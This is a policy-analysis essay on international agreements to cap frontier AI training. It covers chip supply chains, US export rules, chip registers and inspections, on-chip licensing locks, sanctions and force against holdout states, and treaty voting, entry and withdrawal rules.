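Members of an agreement to limit frontier models would need ways to constrain governments that never signed it or that signed and cheated. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a full draft of such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group which argues that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) could cause human extinction.

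The draft starts with the United States and China, which are at first the only members of its Executive Council and must both agree to any active decision. Members may not train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission. The cap is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers have published many of these models and cannot recall them, so the draft limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP.

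Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. They estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A US–China pact without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years before the next developer caught up. A longer pause would depend on the members' leverage over non-members.

### Where is the chip supply chain narrow?

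Making an AI chip takes several steps, usually in different countries. One company designs the chip, and a factory uses lithography machines to print its logic circuits on silicon. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that feed data to the processor. Another plant packages the processor and memory together, and server makers install the finished chips in servers.

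| Stage | Who dominates it | Where the companies are based |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| The most advanced logic chips | TSMC, with about 90% | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea and United States |

Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants run the TSMC process that most AI chips depend on. Inspectors could monitor so few sites fairly easily, and a state would struggle to copy them in secret. The main exception is China, which already makes some notable AI chips in its own factories.

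The draft restricts chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips. Members could normally sell each other chips, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. Outsiders would normally get neither chips nor equipment. The stricter rule for equipment is meant to stop a state from joining, building a chip industry with its partners' machines and then leaving. Chips usually stay useful for only a few years, but a lithography machine can produce them for much longer.

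Taiwan makes this harder, because China claims the island and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

### Would the suppliers refuse to sell?

Access to chips is the kind of members-only benefit that can hold a treaty together. Under the draft, members keep their AI chips and use them under supervision, while outsiders cannot buy any. This ban gives members leverage only if the suppliers are willing to lose the sales.

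American policy on this has been inconsistent. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing licence applications for certain chips bound for China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). According to the Federal Register, a seller may ship to China and Macau at most half as many units of a product as it ships to customers for use in the United States. A holdout that can buy up to one chip for every two sold in America has much less reason to join, though the policy may be a reasonable compromise for a government that wants both revenue and a lead.

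Denial also acts slowly, because it stops a state from adding or replacing chips but does not affect the ones it already has.

### Renting chips from abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent time on American chips in another country, even if it could not buy them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed this view in 2014.

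A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows the gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that the receiving data centre will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. A Chinese company's European subsidiary therefore counts as Chinese.

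Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed adjusted for numerical precision, in a single data centre or a group of linked ones. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores 15,824, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, that many could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. The American rule therefore allows more computing power than the draft agreement could safely leave unmonitored, because the rule is meant to keep China from training at the largest scale and the draft is meant to stop much smaller runs.

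The United States cannot switch off a data centre in Malaysia, so its main threat is to restrict future chip supplies. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Operators that want the next generation of chips have a strong reason to comply. Morrison Foerster thinks the rule makes contestable claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal, so some operators may challenge it.

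The rule is also unusual because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, as BIS (2026) announced. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The rule is open to public comment until 19 January 2027, so its terms may change. It formally repealed most of a January 2025 framework, including the export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An outsider that obtains a finished model's weights does not need the chips to train it.

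A ban on renting chips to outsiders can reduce member states' oversight. When a company rents chips in a member state, that state can inspect the machines and shut them down, which it can't do if the company has its own chips at home. Scher and colleagues would therefore let outsiders rent chips inside the agreement at first, under the same monitoring as everyone else, and treat a ban as a later option. Their approach keeps the holdout dependent on members' chips, while the American approach immediately denies it more computing power but gives it a stronger reason to build its own supply.

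### How many chips reach China anyway?

The best available figure on diversion comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that the firm's data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million of them. One percent of those chips, working together, could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day.

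The estimate comes from a single firm, and the conversion to H100s is rough because newer chips do more work per watt. But even if the true figure is several times smaller, a denial policy that leaks that much can slow a large state but cannot hold it below a cap as low as the draft's.

American officials have responded by requiring licences for exports to more countries. Citing the risk of diversion, they added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand in the November rule, but exempted buyers whose ultimate parent is American. In May, BIS had already reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the licence requirement covers Chinese-owned companies outside China. That requirement dates from November 2023, and the reminder suggests that some exporters had overlooked it.

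Licensing by country treats honest buyers and smugglers alike. It also puts pressure on governments whose help the United States needs. Singapore's customs officers, for example, are better placed than American ones to find diverted chips there.

### Registers and inspections

Export controls give a government little information about a chip after its sale. In the feasibility survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Chester, points out that the controls rely on an ability to verify how buyers use chips and to detect diversion. The controls themselves do not provide that ability.

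The draft agreement would fill this gap with a register. Within 120 days, each member would move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into declared facilities. It would list the chips' locations and serial numbers and update the list at least every 90 days. Members would need to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could report a chip as broken and keep using it.

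Inspectors would also monitor the factories, so they could compare the number of chips made with the number registered. If the factories had made five million chips and the registers accounted for 98% of them, the missing 100,000 could reach the cap in about three hours. Small errors in the count therefore matter, and the members would still need other ways to find hidden sites.

Scher and colleagues estimate how easily intelligence services could find clusters of different sizes. The table adds the time each cluster would need to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming, as they do, that the chips run at half their peak speed.

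| Cluster size (H100s) | How easily others could find it | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | About 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably easily | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Quite hard | 4 months |
| 16 | Very hard | 2 years |

A cluster of around 1,000 chips is dangerous because it might escape notice and could break the cap in under two weeks. The draft relies partly on informers to detect clusters of this size. Members would have to protect people who report violations and offer them and their families asylum. This could work because top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff in total, by the draft's estimate, and a secret project would need some of them or people like them.

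Suspicion could also lead to a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own site. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text with the same training cap, a council of 15 states decides on inspections by majority. Neither arrangement gives inspectors the right to enter a state that has not joined, so members would depend on satellites, intelligence and informers there.

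Data such as power use and network traffic are indirect evidence of AI training. Ansari reports that software can recognise training from such data with 95% accuracy, but only where the cloud provider cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who try to disguise their work. Measuring power use from outside can reveal a large data centre but cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. No published study measures how often this method would raise false alarms.

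### Why does the leverage shrink each year?

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate, from a 2024 study of language models, that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a holdout limited to training runs that use a hundredth of a rival's compute would match the rival's present capability after about 4.2 years (3^4.2 ≈ 100).

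The rate is uncertain, and modest differences in it matter a great deal.

| Holdout's run is smaller by a factor of | Years to catch up if compute needs halve each year | If they fall threefold | If they fall fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 4.3 |

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about 7.2-fold by itself. Another advance of that size would shorten the wait in the main example from 4.2 years to 2.4. Developers also now use AI for a growing share of their research, which may have sped up progress since 2024.

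The same trend would make the register unworkable. If 16 H100s is the largest cluster that members can safely leave unmonitored today, the safe size falls to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual computers, and Scher and colleagues doubt that they could and think it would be wrong to try.

For this reason the draft also restricts research. Members would ban work that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train or more capable, as well as work on better AI chips, while allowing research on uses such as medical diagnosis. The ban would not bind outsiders, but it would deprive them of results they now read in published papers. If a holdout working alone could cut its computing needs only 1.5-fold a year, it would need more than 11 years to overcome a 100-fold disadvantage.

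The ban on restricted research is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce, because the research may need only a few people and ordinary computers, and governments would have to judge which results count as dangerous. Many scientists would resist it even if they accepted limits on chips. Without the ban, though, denying a holdout chips would delay it by a few years at most.

### Could locks in the chips make defection pointless?

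Export controls and inspections leave a cheating state with working chips, but a lock built into the chips could take that advantage away. Petrie and colleagues proposed one such design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), in 2025. As Ansari describes it, a second processor sits with the AI chip inside a sealed, tamper-proof case and monitors every instruction and all data going in or out. This processor can keep count of the FLOP in a training run without counting the same work twice.

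A related design by Petrie puts thousands of small security blocks on the chip itself. Each block holds an allowance that falls as the chip works, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out unless it receives a new licence. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

Suppose a state with 100,000 H100s wants to break the agreement with a training run of 10^27 FLOP, which would take about 117 days. If its chips are unlocked, it can announce its withdrawal and finish the run unless somebody stops it by force. If each chip needs a fresh licence every 30 days, the other members can stop issuing them, and the state completes at most about a quarter of the run before its chips stop working. The state gains little by defecting, so the other members have less reason to suspect that it plans to, and less reason to defect first.

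Scher and colleagues mention similar options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. They leave these out of the main draft, preferring minimal measures.

A lock that needs several governments to approve each licence would let any one of them stop everyone's chips, and a government could use that veto in an unrelated dispute. Hungary held up a loan over an oil pipeline, and a member that could shut down the computers running another country's hospitals or banks would have a far stronger threat. A lock could instead renew licences automatically unless most members object, but then a cheat with enough allies would keep its chips running.

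Ansari found no working prototypes of on-chip metering suitable for governance, and rates the technology as still needing research. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but its designers built them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's own software. The sealed flexHEG case would be easier to protect, but all protection would depend on one component. Nobody has yet published how much the case would slow the chip.

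Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for leading chip firms to develop the new chips, plus another four years before enough of them are in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. By then, at the threefold rate, the computing needed for today's capabilities would have fallen at least 400-fold. Scher and colleagues think fitting locks to existing chips might take only one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Ansari argues that the goal should be chips that reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, because no lock will withstand a determined state forever.

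### Sanctions and force

The draft lists responses to a state that develops superintelligence anyway. Members would normally begin with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If these failed, they could take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizing chip clusters, and military strikes on data centres.

Sanctions would give members more leverage than they did against North Korea, because AI chips come from far fewer suppliers than missile parts do. But they would be least useful against Russia or another permanent member of the Security Council, which could veto UN sanctions against itself.

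The rules on force are meant to limit abuse. A member needs credible evidence, must use no more force than necessary, and may not seize territory or overthrow a government. The member must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions for stopping. The Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards, so one government can decide alone to attack. Other members promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression.

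Critics think it politically unrealistic for members to regulate states that never signed. They also doubt that a superpower would accept a body that could later act against it, noting that the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy after the Second World War. Scher and colleagues reply that such an agreement would arise only if leaders had come to fear superintelligence. Each government would then choose whether to join and get access to supervised chips, or stay out, go without them and risk having others disrupt its projects. On this view, few states would want to stay out.

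The reply explains why states might join, but not why an outsider should accept an attack. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article covers a state's response to an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack. Members' promise not to retaliate also doesn't bind an outsider that is attacked. A country such as Russia could respond with nuclear threats, so in practice members could use force mainly against weaker states.

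Force may also miss what matters, as it did in Iran, where inspectors lost track of the uranium after the 2025 strikes. A project's model weights and methods are much easier to copy and move than uranium, and would probably survive the loss of a data centre. An attack could still deny the project the computing power for its next training run, and would be most useful before a dangerous model existed.

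### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Force could also deter states without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one state tried to gain decisive superiority through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and escalating if necessary to attacks on its power supply or data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. They argue that states can already sabotage each other's projects, so the task is to make the threat clear and keep deterrence stable.

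The proposal avoids the holdout problem, since nobody has to sign anything. It also has no inspectors, and states would have to agree informally on what they were forbidding. Progress towards superintelligence is gradual and mostly invisible from outside, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. A rival may attack an ordinary commercial project if it sets its threshold too low, or act too late if it sets it too high.

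The threat also encourages states to hide and scatter their data centres, which makes monitoring harder. An attack on a power station might start an unwanted war between nuclear powers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shares some of these dangers, but its FLOP limits and declared facilities would at least give governments a common definition of a violation. The main difference between the two proposals is that the treaty turns to sabotage after inspections and sanctions have failed, while mutual assured AI malfunction, proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, begins with the threat of it.

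### Could middle powers act without the superpowers?

If the United States and China both hold out against limits, a coalition of middle powers could try to use the supply chain against them. The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan could refuse to supply chipmaking machines, memory or finished chips to any state that continued to train ever more capable models, and offer supplies to those that stopped.

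In principle this coalition would have more leverage over the United States than any group of safety-minded governments has today, because American chip designers cannot quickly replace TSMC or ASML. But the suppliers also depend on Washington. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American military protection, and ASML relies on American parts, which the United States can restrict under its foreign direct product rule. If the coalition cut off supplies, its companies would lose their best customers, and the data centres that American companies already own would keep running for years.

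One defection could also undo an embargo. If TSMC's American factories kept working, the embargo would hurt other countries more than the United States, its main target. If South Korea kept supplying memory, that would matter less, because Taiwan could still stop most production by withholding processors. A partial threat may be more credible. Suppliers could attach conditions to the next generation of machines, such as admitting their inspectors to large data centres, which would be a smaller concession for the American government than a halt in training.

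The Uppsala memo proposes an alternative in which middle powers pool resources to build competitive models, but this would take several years. Controlling supply offers leverage sooner. The Dutch government's resistance to the MATCH Act shows that it is determined to keep control over ASML's exports. So far it has used that control to defend its own licensing policy, and has not demanded safety limits from the United States in return for cooperation.

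## Which membership, voting and exit rules would suit a frontier-AI agreement?

Leverage over outsiders achieves little if one member can stop the agreement from working. The drafters would have to settle who must join, who makes decisions, how to treat an accused member and how a state can leave. Three published designs each include rules on some of these points.

Scher and colleagues put a council of the United States and China in charge of their draft agreement. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty instead. Developers would have to let governments' AI safety institutes test any model above a compute threshold. If the institutes judged a model an unacceptable risk, states would have to pause its development. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes a cap on training runs as given and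 asks how it should end, assuming that the NATO countries and China sign while some states with weaker AI industries stay out.

| Question | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part? | United States and China | United States and China | NATO countries and China (assumed) |
| Who decides? | A US–China council, by consensus | Safety institutes judge risk and states enforce | All parties agree when to relax the cap |
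| How long does it last? | Indefinitely, with a review every three years | Not specified | Five years, then a two-year extension or an end |
| How can a state leave? | 12 months' notice, giving up its large chip clusters | Not specified | Four months' notice, in extraordinary circumstances |

### Who must join before it takes effect?

If an agreement enters into force after a fixed number of ratifications, no single state can block it. The nuclear-weapon ban took effect this way without any nuclear-armed member, and an AI agreement could likewise begin without any state that trains frontier models. Requiring ratification by named states avoids that problem but lets each of them block the agreement indefinitely, as the test-ban treaty did.

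Drafters could instead weight ratifications by computing power. If the agreement took effect once states with 75% of the world's AI chips had ratified it, only a state with more than a quarter of the chips could block it alone. The International Maritime Organization similarly weights objections by merchant tonnage. But governments would have to agree on each state's share before any inspector had counted the chips.

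Scher and colleagues set deadlines that run from the day their agreement takes effect, but include no article specifying which ratifications would bring it into force. They sketch a gradual route in which the United States and China first issue a joint declaration, then notify each other of major training runs, then test inspection methods together, and only then adopt the full agreement. This would let each government check the other's good faith before giving up much, but more chips would spread to unmonitored places in the meantime.

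The best entry rule depends on the agreement's purpose. Common safety rules do some good no matter which states follow them, so willing states could start among themselves, as they did under the Latin American treaty of 1967. But a cap on training needs both leading powers from the first day.

### Who decides, and by what vote?

The council that Scher and colleagues propose would appoint the head of a technical body, and either power could veto that body's decisions. They argue that requiring consensus makes the limits hard to weaken under short-term pressure. That is a good reason to require consensus for raising the cap, but an unchanged cap also weakens as training becomes more efficient. They assume that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a cap left unchanged for two years would allow models as capable as those that need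 nine times the cap today. A member that wanted looser limits could get them by refusing every update.

The draft partly addresses this with an emergency power. The head of the technical body can change the thresholds at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both powers approve it. If stricter limits instead stayed in force until the council voted to lift them, neither power could end them just by withholding approval. But one official could then impose a mistaken limit on every developer, and a single government could keep it in place.

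Scholefield and colleagues leave the threshold to the safety institutes. Technical staff can act faster than diplomats, and some of the researchers they review want revisions every couple of months. But Scholefield and colleagues don't explain what would happen if the American and Chinese institutes disagreed. An institute might also be able to examine only models developed in its own country. The other institutes would then have to accept, for example, American officials' verdicts on American companies.

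Weighted voting is another option. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes it for a different purpose, a joint project by democracies to build AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founding members. The other members, with 48% between them, could block major decisions but could not outvote the United States. This arrangement might attract Washington, but Beijing would be very unlikely to accept it for limits on its own companies.

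### Should an accused member vote?

Scher and colleagues would let each power veto an inspection of its own sites. Consensus minus one, which excludes the accused member's vote, would be no better in a council of two, because the accuser would decide alone. Any workable rule therefore needs a larger council.

Suppose the council had seven members and five votes could order an inspection. The accused state and one ally could not stop it, even if both voted against it. The IAEA's board decides by simple majority. The leading powers would worry that a hostile majority might use inspections to harass or spy on them. Scher and colleagues include two protections that would help. Members could order at most 20 such inspections a year in any one state, and both the accused and the accuser would have to approve the inspectors. An accused state could block an inspection by rejecting every inspector,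 so the technical body would keep lists of inspectors whom members had already accepted.

### Penalties that take a vote to stop

Snapback restored the UN sanctions on Iran because Russia and China could block it only by winning a vote, and they could not. An AI agreement could likewise stop deliveries of new chips automatically if a member missed a deadline for updating its chip register or kept inspectors out for more than 24 hours. Deliveries would restart only if two-thirds of the council voted to resume them.

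Other members can check whether either trigger has occurred. If a trigger depended on a member's intentions, a rival could set off the penalty with an accusation. Even with checkable triggers, members will sometimes be penalized for an honest delay, so the penalty should be easy to reverse. Some governments may refuse to enforce a penalty they dispute, but that matters less for chips than for oil or banking, because the penalty can work even if only a few supplier states apply it.

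Scher and colleagues propose one rule of this kind. Owners must switch off their chips if the technical body cannot verify what they are doing, but either power could veto that finding. A deadlocked council could therefore leave a government to choose between imposing its own sanctions and using force, with no agreed penalty in between.

Locks inside chips could reduce the number of penalties that members have to vote on. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes locks that apply the same fixed rules to every user from locks that let some party restrict or shut down a particular user's chips. Fixed rules would give a spoiler fewer decisions to block and a bully less to threaten others with, but they would be harder to adapt to unforeseen cases.

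### Who sees what the inspectors find?

Scher and colleagues vary access to information by rank. The United States and China receive everything the technical body collects, unfiltered. The council can share sensitive material with other governments that it invites to its discussions. Ordinary members may receive summaries of the tests on other states' models. The head of the technical body can publish details if that might reduce the risk of human extinction.

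The main precedent is intelligence sharing, where a government that receives a secret normally needs permission from the service that supplied it before passing it on. The technical body would need similar rules because much of its evidence would come from national spy agencies, which would otherwise withhold it. Under these rules, everyone below the top rank would have to accept accusations they could not check. The two powers would face a different risk, since each would in effect hold a list of targets in the other's territory.

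An agreement can restrict access to inspection findings and still publish its methods. Aarne and Petrie recommend publishing how inspectors would oversee chip production, because the participating states are the most likely attackers and would know the procedures anyway. Publication would let independent experts look for weaknesses, and any member could judge whether an inspection followed the rules, even if it could not see the findings.

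### When should the limits end?

Finke surveyed eight agreements, including the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none specifies the conditions under which its purpose is achieved and the whole treaty ends. Their exit clauses mainly deal with states that want to leave early. An AI cap needs termination conditions more than most treaties do, because many supporters want to lift it once developers can build stronger models safely.

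Finke judges possible conditions by four standards, in descending order of importance: whether they track the real level of risk, how far they preserve national sovereignty, whether members can verify them, and whether they have a precedent. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it does not track risk. Progress in safety research tracks risk better but is harder to measure. In one test Finke describes, people spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none got it to answer all ten forbidden questions. After the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Members could also wait for a long period without AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an accident.

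Finke therefore proposes postponing the question. The agreement would run for five years, while a new organisation drew up the conditions for relaxing the cap. All the parties would then have to accept those conditions. If they did not, they could agree to a two-year extension or let the agreement end. Forethought's project would also be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of the project achieving its goal, or by 2045 if that came sooner. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* likewise favours an interim arrangement with a time limit.

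A time limit makes joining easier, since governments will accept stricter terms for five years than for ever. But developers could prepare for the expiry date by stockpiling chips and data in the final year and lobbying against renewal. The NPT had run for 25 years before its parties made it permanent, and five years may not be long enough for members to learn to rely on an agreement in the same way.

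### How much notice should a departing state give?

Several other arms treaties share the NPT's "extraordinary events" clause. The clause restrains a departing state very little, because the state itself judges whether such events have occurred. The United States invoked the same wording to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The notice period matters more, because the state must keep to the rules until that period ends.

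Finke bases the notice period for withdrawal on a scenario in which a state that never joined, and was far behind, obtains enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. A member that wants to stay ahead should be free of the cap by the time the data centre is ready. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so Finke recommends four months' notice. The NPT requires three months, but most treaties require more than four. Four months is at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010.

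The table compares three notice periods, including the 12 months that Scher and colleagues propose. It assumes that the member already has its own data centre and gives notice on the day the outsider starts building.

| Time the outsider needs | Three months' notice | Four months' notice | Twelve months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (the fastest plan for a gigawatt site) | Free 9 months before the outsider is ready | 8 months before | At the same time |
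| 4 months (the fastest so far) | 1 month before | At the same time | 8 months after |
| 2 months | 1 month after | 2 months after | 10 months after |
| None, because its chips are already running | 3 months after | 4 months after | 12 months after |

A member that takes a month to discover the building site is free a month later in every case. Faster construction calls for a shorter notice period, and no period is short enough if outsiders already have spare chips in working data centres. Finke's answer also assumes a cap near the size of today's largest runs. Under Scher and colleagues' far lower cap, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would be enough to exceed it, and an outsider might fit that cluster into an existing building.

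A longer notice period would also give the remaining members more time to respond to the departing state, which may itself be the danger. For this reason, Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, during which the state must move its large clusters and chipmaking equipment out of its territory or make them permanently unusable. A member that left because an outsider was catching up would then have no large clusters or chipmaking equipment left to race with.

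One notice period cannot serve both purposes, so an agreement could treat the two dangers separately. If inspectors or intelligence services confirmed that an outsider was about to pass the cap, the council could raise the cap for every member at once. No member would need to leave for that reason, so the notice period could be long. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. If the council could raise the cap, however, false or exaggerated reports about an outsider could end the restraint on everyone.

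### Three invented cases

A small member might host large foreign-owned data centres and tell a rival outside the agreement what it learns. Under Scher and colleagues' rules, it would have no seat on the council and would see few findings about other states, but it would still know when inspectors were coming to its own sites and could warn the operators. Suspension would not stop the leaks, and expulsion could end inspections before its chips had left the country. It would be better to keep it in the agreement and stop sending it chips, which the technical body could do by refusing to approve deliveries. Scholefield and colleagues' treaty would be more exposed to leaks if that state's institute tested models, because some tests need access to a model's weights. Only governments with a strong record of keeping secrets should run those tests.

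Under Scher and colleagues' rules, a middle power could not block updates to the limits while the council had only two members, but they expect to add others, each with a veto. Finke's rule has the same weakness, because NATO's 32 members and China would all have to accept the conditions for relaxing the cap. If each had the same independent 2% chance of refusing as in the Wassenaar example, all 33 would accept only about 51% of the time. A government that wanted the cap to disappear could also refuse every proposal for five years and then refuse the extension. As a possible remedy, Finke suggests naming a smaller group of states whose agreement is enough.

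For technical updates, a two-thirds vote would be safer than either rule. If an objecting state had few chips, the others could let it keep its old limit, since it could not build anything dangerous under that limit. They would have to be more careful with a state that makes essential equipment, because it could respond to losing a vote by cooperating less on exports. They would need to find out what that state wanted and whether they could accept its terms.

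In the last case, the United States or China announces that it will leave. Finke's rules would hold it to the cap for four more months, if it chose to honour them. Scher and colleagues would require it to spend a year dismantling its own data centres under the supervision of its main rival, which no leading power is likely to do. The other power could threaten to cut off its chip supply. That threat would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and it will weaken against China as Chinese factories improve. In Forethought's project, every founding government would have switches that could shut down the shared data centres. But Aarne and Petrie accept that no mechanism could stop a country with its own chip industry from making new chips without locks.

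No voting rule can bind a state that the agreement cannot work without, because if the council outvotes that state, it can leave and defeat the agreement's purpose. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, go further and argue that states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, so binding limits on American developers would only help rivals catch up. Their objection is strongest against a treaty without China or inspections, and all three designs include China. They also doubt that competing states would give inspectors the access to models and code that verification requires.

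Exit rules can still make a leading power's departure less dangerous. If inspectors stay throughout the notice period, the other leading power knows that no forbidden training run has started at the declared sites, so it has less reason to start its own and has time to bargain. Much of this depends on the departing state's goodwill, which is more likely if it does not have to give up all its chips to leave. For the leading powers, a long notice period with full inspections may achieve more than requiring them to give up their chips first.

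### Does a small council have the authority to decide?

Small councils decide quickly, but most states would have no vote in them. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China could amend the agreement by themselves, and the changes would apply to every party. Other members could only recommend amendments. A state that objected to a change could escape it only by leaving the agreement and giving up its large clusters.

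Forethought admits that the nine founding members it proposes are "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". It argues that a small group can agree sooner, and that the realistic alternative may be control by one country. That argument is reasonable for a decision that has to be made within days, but weaker for permanent duties, which governments will resent if they had no part in writing them, much as India resents the NPT.

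The agreement would depend on customs officers finding smuggled chips and on host governments admitting inspectors, and a government that resents having no say has less reason to help. Forethought would offer countries that stop training frontier models cheap access to the project's AI and a share of its profits, even if they did not join. Scher and colleagues would let invited states take part in the council's discussions without a vote.

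For a firmer guarantee, the agreement could leave urgent technical changes to the council but let two-thirds of all members overturn an amendment within, say, 90 days. This would give smaller states some power without letting any one of them block a decision. The leading powers might resist even that, and they could press smaller states for their votes, as the United States did before the 2025 vote on shipping emissions.
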